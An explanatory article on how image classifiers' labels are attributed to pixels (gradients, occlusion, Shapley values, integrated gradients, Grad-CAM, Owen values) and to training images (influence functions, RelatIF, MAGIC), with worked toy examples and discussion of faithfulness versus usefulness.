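# Explaining an Image Classifier's Label by Its Pixels: How It Is Done, Whether It Is Accurate and Whether It Helps

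## What it means to explain a label by its pixels

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "baseball" or "greyhound", to a digital image. Most are neural networks, which compute the label through a long series of simple arithmetic operations. The constants in those operations are fitted to example images, not chosen by a programmer, so reading the code does not reveal why a photograph got its label.

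A pixel-level explanation is one attempt to give the reason for a classifier's label. It assigns each pixel a number, positive if the pixel raised the classifier's score for the label and negative if the pixel lowered it. Researchers have computed roughly this kind of number for deep networks since about 2013. The terminology is inconsistent. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* lists seven names for the methods and their output, including "sensitivity map", "feature relevance" and "pixel attribution", the last of which is the plainest.

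### Images, scores and training

A digital image is a table whose cells are called pixels. Each pixel usually holds three numbers from 0 to 255, called pixel values, one each for red, green and blue. A square image with 224 pixels to a side, a common input size for classifiers, has 50,176 pixels and 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 pixel values. The classifier receives only these values. No outline marks where the ball ends and the grass begins, and the red stitching is a few hundred reddish triples of numbers among whitish ones.

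Mathematically, the classifier is a function that takes in 150,528 numbers and returns one number, called a score or logit, for each available label. There may be a thousand labels, and the classifier picks the one with the highest score.

The simplest function of this type gives each pixel value x a weight w of its own, multiplies the two, and adds up the products together with a constant b:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₅₀₅₂₈x₁₅₀₅₂₈ + b

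*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts with this linear score because the important pixel values are easy to identify as the ones with large weights. A deep network, by contrast, passes the pixel values through many layers with non-linear steps in between, so the effect of one value depends on the others. A red pixel may raise the score for "baseball" when it sits in a curved line of red pixels on white, but have no effect in a field of poppies. Dividing a deep network's score among the pixels therefore takes a special method, and there are many competing ones.

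Scores can be any size, positive or negative, so programs normally convert them into probabilities before displaying them. The conversion (the "softmax") raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides by the total over all labels. If there are only three labels, with scores of 5 for "baseball", 3 for "golf ball" and 1 for "bagel", the probability of "baseball" is about 87%. If the score for "golf ball" then falls to 1, the probability of "baseball" rises to 96%, although its own score hasn't changed. When Simonyan and colleagues generated images typical of a label, they worked with scores because a program can raise a label's probability just by lowering the other labels' scores. Likewise, a pixel that made "baseball" more probable might have been evidence for a baseball, or only evidence against a golf ball.

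The weights come from training. A computer starts with roughly random weights, runs a labelled image through the network, and compares the resulting probabilities with the label a person gave the image. It then adjusts every weight slightly to make that label more probable. After many repetitions, the network gets most of its training images right and may also get many new ones right. Simonyan and colleagues trained their network on 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. Its top choice was wrong for 39.7% of the images in a separate validation set, which was about typical for a single network in 2013.

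The training labels apply to whole images and don't mark which pixels show the ball. If most of the photographs labelled "baseball" also contain mown grass or a leather glove, green or brown pixels can acquire weight too, because they help predict the label. This is a large part of why people want to look at the pixels.

### The same answer in words and as a picture

Suppose that a network has labelled a photograph "baseball" and somebody asks why. With invented numbers, a pixel-level answer in words might begin like this:

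> The score for "baseball" is 9.0. An entirely black image would score 1.5. Of the 7.5-point difference, the pixel in row 96, column 110 contributed 0.0021 and its right-hand neighbour 0.0018. The pixel in row 12, column 200 subtracted 0.0007.

The list continues for another 50,173 pixels, and reading all of it aloud at one pixel per second would take almost fourteen hours. Hardly any single pixel matters, because the average contribution is 7.5 divided by 50,176, or about 0.00015 points.

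The black image is the baseline, the reference that stands for "pixel absent". A pixel's contribution is a difference from something, so measuring it requires some baseline. In this example the contributions also add up exactly to the gap between the two scores. This property is called completeness, and only some methods guarantee it. A fuller explanation could also identify the training images that gave the network its weights.

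Adding up the contributions over sixteen large squares makes the answer short enough to print:

| | Columns 1–56 | Columns 57–112 | Columns 113–168 | Columns 169–224 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows 1–56 | −0.2 | +0.1 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Rows 57–112 | +0.1 | +1.9 | +2.2 | −0.1 |
| Rows 113–168 | 0.0 | +1.6 | +2.4 | +0.2 |
| Rows 169–224 | −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.4 |

The sixteen numbers still total 7.5. A heat map uses individual pixels instead of coarse squares. It turns each pixel's number into a colour, for instance red for a positive contribution and blue for a negative one, with paler shades for smaller amounts. The colours are then laid over the photograph. Here a viewer would see, in about a second, a red patch on the ball in the middle and some blue towards the corners.

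A heat map is quicker to read than the numbers behind it because it leaves out the exact amounts and usually the separate colours. To get a single value per pixel, Simonyan and colleagues took the largest of the three numbers for red, green and blue, ignoring sign. Their maps therefore show how sensitive the score is to each pixel, but a bright spot may be a place where more light would have lowered the label's score. Two heat maps that look alike can mean different things, depending on how they were made.

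### An argument about a baseball

In 2015 a few people argued in an online discussion about whether this kind of answer counts as an explanation. They had in mind images that look like static or abstract patterns to a person but that a neural network labels with high confidence.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) had recently produced such images in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, using a kind of artificial evolution. Their program started with random pixel values, changed some of them at random, ran the result through a trained network, and kept the new image if the network gave some label a higher probability than it had for any earlier image. After 20,000 rounds, the program had images of pure noise that the network assigned to 45 of the 1,000 classes with at least 99% probability, though the median probability across classes was about 22%. A second version, which built its images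 from regular shapes and repetitions, reached a median of 88% after only 5,000 rounds.

One commenter guessed how someone might make an image like this. They would start with a random image, to which the network gives perhaps a 0.01% chance of being a baseball. For each pixel in turn, they would check whether making it slightly brighter raises that estimate or, failing that, whether making it slightly dimmer does, and keep whichever change helps. After the last pixel, the estimate would be very high, but the image would look much the same to a person. The commenter concluded that if the label results from thousands of such nudges, the program can in principle explain it after all. The explanation would be that every pixel very slightly raises the estimate for "baseball".

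Nobody made the published images in exactly this way, but one technique Nguyen and colleagues used, gradient ascent, is similar. It calculates, for all the pixels at once, which direction of change would raise the network's probability for the label, changes the image slightly in that direction, and repeats until the probability reaches 99.99%. Training adjusts the weights while holding the images fixed, and gradient ascent does the reverse. The commenter's conclusion doesn't depend on how the images were made, but it does require the score to break down into small contributions from single pixels, as the invented answer above does.

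Another participant objected that an explanation listing how every pixel counts for or against a label is as complex as the procedure it is supposed to explain. It is also unstable, the critic said, because a small change in the hue or in the red, green and blue values would produce a completely different list of reasons. People, by contrast, can look at photographs of a baseball in different light, at different sizes and from different angles, and give practically the same justification each time, that it shows a roughly round white field with bands of stitching curving across it. The critic thought this ability to compress was what mattered, and that it also lets people see a kettle in a cloud and point to the spout without concluding that there is a kettle in the sky. Pixel weights don't allow this, in the critic's view, unless somebody writes more software to translate them into lines,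 curves and depth, and that software would in effect be part of the system.

Another commenter doubted that the explanation would change so much. The commenter argued that if someone adds more and more noise to a real photograph of a baseball, people will eventually be unable to see the ball, but the information may still be there, and a noise-reduction program might recover it. Someone who adjusts random noise pixel by pixel may be making the same kind of picture, with a baseball in it that people can't see. The critic conceded that this was possible, but thought it far more probable that the person adjusting the pixels was exploiting the network's weaknesses, since a network that could find the ball under all that noise would be astonishingly robust.

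The published "baseball" was a difficult example for everyone in this argument. It came from the version of the program that built regular patterns, and Nguyen and colleagues describe it as having red stitching on a white background. They did not think a person would call it a baseball unprompted, but they noted that, for many of their patterned images, people can begin to see the reason for the label once they know what it is. So the image contained at least some of the features that the critic had listed as the human reasons for the label, even though it contained no ball.

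### Faithful, or useful, and to whom

Part of the trouble is that the participants wanted different things from an explanation, and it helps to consider these separately. The person who proposed the pixel-by-pixel account cared whether the program could report what had produced its output, while the critic cared whether people could use that report.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the classifier computes, so an explanation can be faithful even when the label is wrong. *Saliency Maps* includes a photograph of an octopus that the well-known network VGG-16 labelled "eel" with a probability of 70%. A faithful explanation has to show what in the image led to that label, even if it makes little sense to a person, so a map that neatly picked out the features of an octopus would be suspect.

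Looking at a heat map is a poor way to judge its faithfulness. The same chapter has a picture of a dog beside a book, which the network labelled "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. Two of the three methods shown highlighted the dog and some areas around the book, while the third highlighted only the book. The third map may be wrong, or the network may have relied on the book for reasons nobody would guess. As the chapter puts it, "We do not have a ground truth for the explanations". This is a serious problem because an explanation would be most valuable when the network does something unexpected, and in those cases a faithful map can look as odd as a broken one.

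An explanation is useful to the degree that it helps a person do a stated task better than they would without it. A complete printout of a network's weights and every multiplication it performed would be perfectly faithful but useless to almost everybody. The opposite failure, an explanation that seems helpful but isn't faithful, is harder to notice. For example, a program that traces the outlines in a photograph without consulting the classifier would often produce an attractive picture of a greyhound. The picture might help someone find the dog, but it could not help them find out whether the classifier had used the dog to choose its label.

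Whether an explanation helps depends on the task, because people who ask "why this label?" need different things. A developer looking for faults may only want to know whether the network relies on the grass when it should rely on the ball. A rough map could be enough for that, even with small errors in individual pixels. It helps if the developer finds more faults, or finds them sooner.

A clinician who checks a program's diagnosis from a scan has to decide whether to accept it. The map helps if the clinician is right more often with it, including by overruling the program when it is wrong. Making the clinician more confident is not enough, since confidence in a wrong diagnosis is harmful.

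A person affected by the label, such as someone a face-recognition gate has turned away, may want grounds for a complaint or may want to know what to do differently next time. A list of 50,176 pixel contributions might not help with either, even if it is entirely accurate.

Faithfulness and usefulness also require different experiments. A researcher can test faithfulness with only the classifier and some images, for example by altering the pixels that an explanation ranks highest and recording how the classifier's score changes. Testing usefulness requires people, a task with a known right answer, and a comparison group that does the task without the explanation.

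## How one pixel's contribution is calculated

In a linear classifier, each pixel value contributes its weight times the value to the score. If a red value of 200 has a weight of 0.0001, it adds 0.02 points. Changing the red value to 0 would lower the score by 0.02 points, whatever the other 150,527 values were. A pixel's contribution is the sum of the contributions from its red, green and blue values. The constant b isn't part of any pixel's contribution and equals the score of an all-black image.

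If the baseline is another image, with values x′ᵢ, value i contributes wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), and the contributions still add up to the difference between the two images' scores. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) note in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that people who work with linear models regularly inspect these products to debug a prediction. None of this is disputed for linear models, but finding an equivalent for a deep network is difficult.

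### Two pixels that depend on each other

Imagine a network with only two pixels, each holding one number from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and this score:

f = x₁ · x₂²

The score is 1 when both pixels are white and 0 when either is black. The baseline, with both pixels black, scores 0, so the difference to divide between the two pixels is 1 point.

Suppose someone starts from the baseline and turns x₁ white, which leaves the score unchanged. Turning x₂ white then raises the score to 1, so x₂ seems to have contributed everything. In the opposite order, x₁ seems to have contributed everything. In a linear classifier, a pixel adds the same amount in any order, but here the amount depends on which pixels are already white. The contribution of x₁ is therefore undefined until someone picks a rule for dividing the point between the two pixels, and researchers have proposed dozens of rules.

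### Gradient and occlusion

The gradient is the slope of the score with respect to one pixel value while the others stay fixed:

Gᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

In the example, the slopes are x₂² for the first pixel and 2x₁x₂ for the second. At (1, 1) they equal 1 and 2. When x₂ rises from 1 to 1.01, the score rises from 1 to 1.0201, about twice as much, which matches the slope of 2. The maps of Simonyan and colleagues show slopes of this kind. They take little computation, because one run forwards through the network and one backwards give the slopes for all the pixel values at once.

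A slope describes how the score would respond to a tiny change in a pixel, so the slopes don't divide the score among the pixels. Here the two slopes add up to 3, although there is only one point to share. Multiplying each slope by its pixel's value, as in the linear case, leaves the total at 3 because both values are 1.

Occlusion replaces the pixel with its baseline value and measures how far the score falls:

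Oᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ)

Blacking out either pixel takes the score from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives each pixel 1, for a total of 2. This counts the same point twice, once for each pixel. Each number is still the correct drop in score when that pixel alone is blacked out.

Both methods do worse on another function:

f = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

At (1, 1) the pixels sum to 2, but the score can't exceed 1. Changing either pixel slightly doesn't change the score, so both gradients are 0. Blacking out one pixel leaves a sum of 1 and the score is still 1, so occlusion also gives 0 to both. Both methods therefore attribute none of the score to either pixel, even though blacking out both would lower it to 0.

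Networks contain many steps that level off like this, a problem that *Saliency Maps* describes as saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues based a requirement on it, which they call sensitivity. If an image and its baseline differ in a single value and get different scores, that value must receive a non-zero attribution. The gradient can fail this even with one pixel, if the score rises up to some brightness and is flat beyond it. Occlusion always meets the requirement because it changes the value all the way to the baseline at once. But the requirement doesn't cover min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1), where the image and its baseline differ in two values, so a method can meet it and still give both pixels 0.

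### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to share out what a group of players achieves together. Here the players are pixels. Start from the baseline, switch the pixels to their real values one at a time in a random order, and note how much the score changes when pixel i arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

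φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of pixels that doesn't include pixel i. Here n is the number of pixels, and v(S) is the score when the pixels in S have their real values and the rest have their baseline values. The fraction in front is the share of orderings of the pixels in which exactly the pixels in S come before pixel i.

Two pixels can come in only two orders. For x₁ · x₂², the pixel that comes last raises the score by 1, and for min(1, x₁ + x₂), the pixel that comes first does, so in both cases each pixel gets 1/2 on average. In every order, the changes in score add up to the image's score minus the baseline's, and so do their averages. Shapley values therefore have the completeness property.

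The Shapley value is provably the only rule that is complete, gives nothing to a player who never makes a difference, treats interchangeable players alike, and, when two games are added together, adds each player's shares. People often cite this theorem as the reason to use Shapley values. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, object that the theorem takes v as given, while researchers define v in several ways that give very different results.

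Some versions average the score over examples in the data that agree with the pixels still present, instead of painting the absent pixels black. Sundararajan and Najmi show a problem with this approach, using the function y², which ignores its other input, x. In their data, x = 5 occurs only together with y = 5, so learning that x = 5 also reveals y, and x receives half of the 22.5 points. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so this version could easily credit a pixel that the classifier ignores, which would get 0 with a fixed baseline image.

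### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a method that repairs the gradient by measuring it in many places. It fades the baseline gradually into the image, computes every pixel's slope at each stage of the fade, averages the slopes, and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The number α runs from 0, which gives the baseline, to 1, which gives the photograph. With a black baseline, the images in between are darker versions of the photograph.

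In the example, both pixels equal α at each stage. The slope for x₁ is x₂² = α², which averages 1/3 as α goes from 0 to 1. The slope for x₂ is 2x₁x₂ = 2α², which averages 2/3. Each pixel changes by 1, so its attribution equals its average slope, and the two attributions add up to 1. For min(1, x₁ + x₂), both slopes are 1 until the score reaches its ceiling halfway through the fade, and 0 after that. Each slope averages 1/2, so the method attributes 1/2 to each pixel even though the gradient at the final image is 0.

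A program replaces the integral with a sum over m equally spaced stages. For x₁ · x₂², four stages give contributions of 0.47 and 0.94, which total 1.41 instead of 1. A hundred stages give 0.338 and 0.677, which total 1.015. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 stages usually bring the sum within 5% for real networks. They recommend comparing the total with the difference between the two scores and adding stages if they are not close.

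That check catches bad arithmetic, but it can't show that the total has been divided correctly among the pixels, because any other smooth route from the baseline to the image also gives attributions with the correct total. If the route brightens x₁ fully before starting on x₂, the attributions are 0 and 1. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* that the straight fade is a poor route for photographs. It brings in fine texture at the same rate as large shapes, and fine texture can make a network's slopes erratic, which leaves speckles on the heat map. Their route brings in the largest components of the difference first. They report cleaner maps, but they say the mathematics behind their route doesn't guarantee a more faithful result.

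### Where the four methods disagree

These are the attributions for the two pixels at (1, 1), with a black baseline:

| | x₁ · x₂² | Total | min(1, x₁ + x₂) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 and 2 | 3 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/3 and 2/3 | 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 |

Shapley values and integrated gradients are both complete, but they divide the credit for x₁ · x₂² differently. The Shapley calculation uses only pixels that are fully on or fully off, and squaring 1 or 0 doesn't change it, so the two pixels get equal credit. Integrated gradients fades the pixels gradually through the greys, where squaring does change the value.

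The two methods also disagree on other functions. For the cube of x₁ + x₂ at (5, 1), Sundararajan and Najmi calculate contributions of 180 and 36 with integrated gradients, in proportion to the inputs, but 170 and 46 with Shapley values. For a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs, integrated gradients at (1, 3) give the smaller input all the credit for the output of 1, while Shapley values split it equally. The inventors of integrated gradients admit that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

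The two methods are closely related. If each pixel's change is divided into many tiny steps and Shapley values are calculated with every step as a separate player, the result approaches integrated gradients when the function is smooth. Integrated gradients also have uniqueness theorems, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers had found counterexamples to the original claims, and they offer four replacements. Each replacement shows that integrated gradients is the only method that meets a particular list of requirements, so it supports choosing the method only if the reader accepts that list.

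Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey such methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that all of them make assumptions, and that which of two methods is correct usually depends on which requirements one prefers. The methods disagree beyond toy functions too. The survey cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same ranking.

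Still, someone with a specific question can often choose a method. Occlusion measures exactly how the classifier's score would change if one pixel went black, but it is no use to someone who needs the pixels' contributions to add up to the total score.

### What the baseline does

Integrated gradients multiplies by the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), which is 0 when the pixel and the baseline are both black, so the pixel's attribution is exactly 0 however the network uses it. Occlusion and Shapley values with a black baseline have the same property, since replacing black with black changes nothing. A network might recognise a black cat entirely by its fur, yet the blackest parts of the fur would get an attribution of 0. With a white baseline, the pure white leather of a baseball would also get 0, and the stitching would have to account for more of the score.

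The attributions explain why the image scores differently from an all-black one, so a pixel that is already black correctly gets zero. But a viewer who doesn't know that the baseline is black will probably think the network ignored the parts of the image that are blank on the map.

Sundararajan and colleagues chose a black image as the baseline for photographs because it shows no objects and its score is near zero. They warn that a low score alone isn't enough. Someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that it scores zero for "elephant", but using it as the baseline would mix traces of the microscope into the explanation of an elephant.

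Other common baselines are the average image, a blurred copy of the image, and a random training image. *FRInGe* (2026) describes *expected gradients*, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines drawn from the data. The result depends less on any one baseline, but the image is then compared with a collection of images, which is harder to picture.

Some tasks have a natural baseline. For microscope slides of tissue, *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) explains a tumour label with patches from tumour-free slides as the baseline, so the map shows what separates this slide from a healthy one. Any feature that matches the baseline always gets a contribution of zero, which can also be useful. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest explaining a refused loan with a baseline that matches the applicant in everything the applicant can't change, such as age. The explanation then attributes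 the refusal only to things the applicant could change.

It is hard to say in general how much the choice of baseline matters. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tries twelve baselines with a variant of the method and finds that their effects depend on the network. On the network EVA-02, constant baselines such as all zeros and all ones scored between 0.537 and 0.538 on a deletion test, where lower is better, and a blurred baseline scored 0.564. These scores are averages over many images. Switching from a black baseline to a white one can completely change the attributions of the black and white pixels in one image while barely changing the average.

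### SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM

Many of the experiments on pixel explanations use two further methods, both of which start from gradients.

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image, computes the gradient map, repeats this with fresh noise and averages the maps:

R(x) = (1/N) Σ M(x + gⱼ)

M is the gradient map and gⱼ is the noise in copy j. According to *Saliency Maps*, the inventors suggest about 50 copies, with noise whose standard deviation is 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values. The idea is that slopes fluctuate a lot over tiny distances, because training doesn't favor smooth slopes, and that averaging removes the fluctuation. Averaging doesn't fix saturation. For min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1), noise at the 20% level brings the sum below 1 in only about one in 5,000 copies, so both pixels still get practically 0.

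Grad-CAM works on regions. It applies to convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image and record in a grid, called a feature map, how strongly each filter responds at each place. Later layers do the same to the feature maps of earlier ones, and the grids get coarser along the way. Grad-CAM usually takes the feature maps A¹, A² and so on from the last convolutional layer and gives each one a weight αₖ, which is the average slope of the label's score with respect to the cells of that map. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative results to zero:

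L = max(0, Σ αₖAᵏ)

Suppose two maps have weights 0.5 and −0.2, and their values in one cell are 4 and 3. The cell gets 2.0 − 0.6 = 1.4. If the values were 1 and 4, the sum would be −0.3 and the cell would get 0, because negative sums are set to 0. The final map therefore never shows evidence against a label.

A program then enlarges the small grid to the size of the photograph. If the grid has 7 × 7 cells and the image is 224 × 224 pixels, each cell corresponds to a block of 32 × 32 pixels. The resulting smooth heat map is based on only 49 separate numbers, although it looks as if each pixel had its own. Those numbers don't necessarily add up to the score.

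### Getting by with fewer runs

Computing the gradient takes one forward and one backward run of the classifier, and integrated gradients take at most a few hundred of each. Occluding one pixel at a time in a 224-by-224-pixel image takes 50,177 forward runs, one for the original image and one for each pixel.

Exact Shapley values cannot be computed in practice. Each pixel can be added after any set of the other 50,175, and there are 2⁵⁰¹⁷⁵ such sets, a number with 15,105 digits. A better algorithm is unlikely to make the exact calculation feasible, because it belongs to a class of counting problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

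A program can estimate a pixel's contribution by averaging over random orders of adding pixels. A single order takes about 50,000 runs of the classifier, because the pixels are added one at a time. A thousand orders would take about 50 million runs, or 14 hours at a thousand images per second. Practical programs therefore use a manageable number of random sets of pixels.

Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, object more fundamentally to the usual sampling, which fills in the absent values from other examples in the data. They consider the classifier's scores for the resulting mixtures irrelevant because the mixtures are unlike anything it was trained on. They accept that such scores describe how the classifier behaves across all possible inputs, but they think people usually want to know how it behaves on the kind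 of data it was built for. Replacing some of a photograph's pixels with black has the same drawback. The dimmed photographs used in integrated gradients are recognisable, but the nearly black ones are not typical either.

Another way out is to treat groups of pixels as single players. Divide the image into two halves and measure what one half adds to the score, once with the other half at its baseline values and once with the other half visible, and average the two results. Then divide each half again, and so on down a tree. This gives the Owen value, after the game theorist Guillermo Owen. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, write it as a rule that applies to itself:

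Ωᵢ(Q, T) = ½ Ωᵢ(Q ∪ T₂, T₁) + ½ Ωᵢ(Q, T₁)

T is a region that splits into T₁, which contains pixel i, and T₂, which doesn't. Q is the set of pixels already visible. When a region isn't split any further, the program measures how much the classifier's output changes when the whole region is added to Q, and divides that change equally among the region's pixels. The rule saves computation by skipping sets in which another branch of the tree is only partly visible, so the Owen value approximates the Shapley value.

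Even so, the number of runs grows as 4ᵈ for a tree of depth d. A balanced tree needs about 16 levels to get from a whole photograph to single pixels, which would take about four billion runs. The program therefore limits the number of runs and always splits the region with the largest total attribution next. Rashid and colleagues used limits of 100, 500 and 1,000 runs. At two runs per split, 1,000 runs produce about 500 regions, averaging 100 pixels each. The output gives a number for every pixel, but most pixels have the same number as their neighbours.

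The shape of the regions therefore matters. An older program, Partition SHAP, cuts rectangles in half. ShapBPT starts with single pixels and merges neighbouring regions, preferring small, compact ones with similar colours, until one region covers the image. The merges form a tree, and undoing them from the top splits the image along lines that tend to follow the outlines of objects. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) also calculates Owen values on a hierarchy like this, for example by first separating a car from its background.

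Rashid and colleagues found that their tree consistently beat the rectangles, but a later comparison was less favourable. Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026), in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, ran both programs with their published settings on a standard network, ResNet-50. Partition SHAP did better when they deleted the top-ranked pixels, scoring 0.066 against ShapBPT's 0.125 (lower is better). ShapBPT did better at placing credit in the correct quarter of a collage of four photographs, with 84% against 75%.

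Danese and colleagues were mainly interested in much larger images, microscope slides of lymph nodes with 1.0 to 5.5 billion pixels. They estimated that ShapBPT would have needed 1.8 terabytes of memory for these. Their own method, WaFR, uses an occlusion search instead of Shapley values. It divides the slide into 16 squares, replaces each in turn with a very coarse version of itself, and records how far the tumour score falls. It then takes only the squares whose effect is more than a quarter of the largest, splits each into four, and repeats the procedure on the pieces. Afterwards it uses 127 random masks, each covering many places at once, to estimate the importance of whatever the search left unresolved. The median slide took 176 runs in total.

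The smallest unit in this search is a patch 224 pixels wide, so each patch has as many pixels as the entire baseball photograph. The resulting numbers rank the patches and don't add up to the score. The search can also miss relevant patches, as its designers acknowledge. If either of two distant patches is enough for the tumour label, covering only one changes nothing, as with the pixels in min(1, x₁ + x₂), and the search may miss both. WaFR located tumours better on average than the other methods that only need to run the classifier, but Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internal feature maps, located them better still.

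## How a pixel's weight is traced to the training images

A pixel attribution treats the network's weights as fixed. It can show that the red pixels on the stitching raised the score for "baseball", but not why the network responds to red stitching. The usual explanation, "because of correlations in the training data", is too vague to check. A checkable explanation would identify the training images responsible, and ideally the pixels in them.

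Training data attribution gives every training image a number for how much it influenced a particular prediction. In principle, this influence is the change in the prediction when the network is retrained without the image. Unlike removing a pixel, removing a training image doesn't require choosing a colour to stand for "absent". But CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, so measuring the influence of each one this way would take 50,000 training runs.

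Most methods estimate the change in the loss, which measures how badly the network did on an image. For a classifier, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label. A probability of 87% gives a loss of 0.14, and 1% gives 4.6. A training image helped with a query image (the one whose label is being explained) if the query's loss would have been higher had the network been trained without that training image.

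### Influence functions

Statisticians worked out influence functions in the 1970s to find the observations that a fitted model depends on most. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied them to neural networks. Instead of removing a training image, they ask what would happen if it counted very slightly more in training. A program can calculate the answer without training again:

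I = −qᵀ H⁻¹ g

Here g lists the slopes of the training image's loss with respect to each of the network's weights, and q lists the same slopes for the query image. H, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the average training loss, so it describes how steeply that loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. The product −H⁻¹g is the direction and rate at which the weights would move if the training image were given more emphasis, and multiplying it by q gives I, the resulting rate of change in the query's loss. A negative I means that the training image helped reduce the query's loss. Removing one of n images reduces its emphasis by 1/n, so it should change the query's loss by about −I/n.

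For example, suppose a model has a single weight θ and predicts θ for every input. The training values are 1, 1, 1 and 5, and the loss is half the squared error, so training sets θ to the average, 2. The slope g is θ minus the training value, which is −3 for the 5 and 1 for each of the others, and H is 1. Giving the 5 more emphasis raises θ at a rate of 3. The 5 is one of four values, so removing it should lower θ by 3/4, to 1.25. The average of the remaining values is 1. The estimate is somewhat too high because it assumes that θ changes at the same rate all the way to removal.

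The derivation assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped and that training has reached the bottom. A simple classifier of handwritten digits meets both conditions. Koh and Liang retrained one repeatedly, each time leaving out one of the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence, and the predicted and actual changes matched closely. Some of the harmful images had the right label. For example, one 7 made the classifier less sure that the query was a 7 because the two looked so different.

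Deep networks break both assumptions, since their loss isn't bowl-shaped and training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum. The Hessian of a network with ten million weights also has 100 trillion entries, so programs have to approximate its effect.

### The same few images for every query

In the example with one weight, the 5 has three times the influence of any other value, whatever the query is. Similarly, a network classifier fits an unusual or mislabelled image badly, so the slopes in g are large and the image comes near the top of the list for many unrelated queries.

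In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) listed the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. These 50,000 entries included only 4,869 different images, and the network gave the correct labels of those images an average probability of just 51%.

Their remedy, RelatIF, divides each influence by the length of H⁻¹g, which measures how far the training image moves the weights overall. An image then ranks highly only if a large share of its effect is on the query. With RelatIF, the same lists contained 26,430 different images, with an average probability of 93%.

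The original lists correctly identified influential images. When Barshan and colleagues retrained a digit classifier without the top image on a list, removing the influence function's choice changed the classifier about ten times as much as removing RelatIF's. Seeing the same mislabelled photograph repeatedly may help a developer who wants to clean up the training set, but it is less helpful to someone who asks about a greyhound and gets the mislabelled truck that also came up for the baseball.

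*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) shows that RelatIF's scores don't depend on the training labels, at least for a model with one output. That would explain why mislabelled images drop out of the lists, but it also makes RelatIF a doubtful tool for finding them.

### Comparing gradients by their angle

A cheaper method leaves out the Hessian and compares only the directions of the two lists of slopes:

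S = (q · g) / (‖q‖ ‖g‖)

This score, the cosine similarity of gradients, runs from −1 to 1 and estimates whether a small training step on the training image would also lower the query's loss. Suppose the query's gradient is q = (1, 0), an ordinary training image has gradient g = (0.8, 0.6), and an outlier has g = (5, 12). The outlier has the larger dot product with q (5 versus 0.8), but the ordinary image has the larger cosine (0.8 versus 5/13, or about 0.38).

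Because the formula discards length, an image that barely moves the weights can still score close to 1, and the score doesn't estimate what would happen if the image were missing. The formula also leaves out the Hessian. In Koh and Liang's digit classifier, leaving it out made every training image with the query's label look helpful, including the harmful 7.

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, nevertheless prefer the cosine. They point out that it ranks images much as RelatIF does with a heavily simplified Hessian. In their tests, the cosine also returned images that looked like the query, while influence functions returned odd ones. Looking like the query is a weak test, though, because a program that ignored the network and searched for similar photographs would pass it.

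The same caution applies to more encouraging results about influence functions. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) reports that the training images rated most helpful for a photograph labelled "samosa" were other golden-brown, triangular samosas, and *f-INE* (2025) finds a similar pattern with its own method. Neither result establishes that the network would have done worse without those images.

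### Checking the estimates by retraining

The direct way to check a prediction of how training images affect a model is to remove some of the images, retrain, and compare the result with the prediction. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, did this on CIFAR-10, leaving out a random 1% of the images each time. The best earlier methods predicted the resulting losses with a rank correlation of only about 0.25, while their method reached 0.96.

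MAGIC calculates the influence function exactly instead of approximating it from the finished network. It works backwards through the whole training run and adds up how much a little more emphasis on each image at each step would have changed the final loss. Training normally starts from random weights and takes the images in random order, so the same images can produce different networks, and earlier methods could at best predict an average over them. Ilyas and Engstrom hold every random choice fixed, so their result applies to one particular network, which is what someone asking about a particular label wants.

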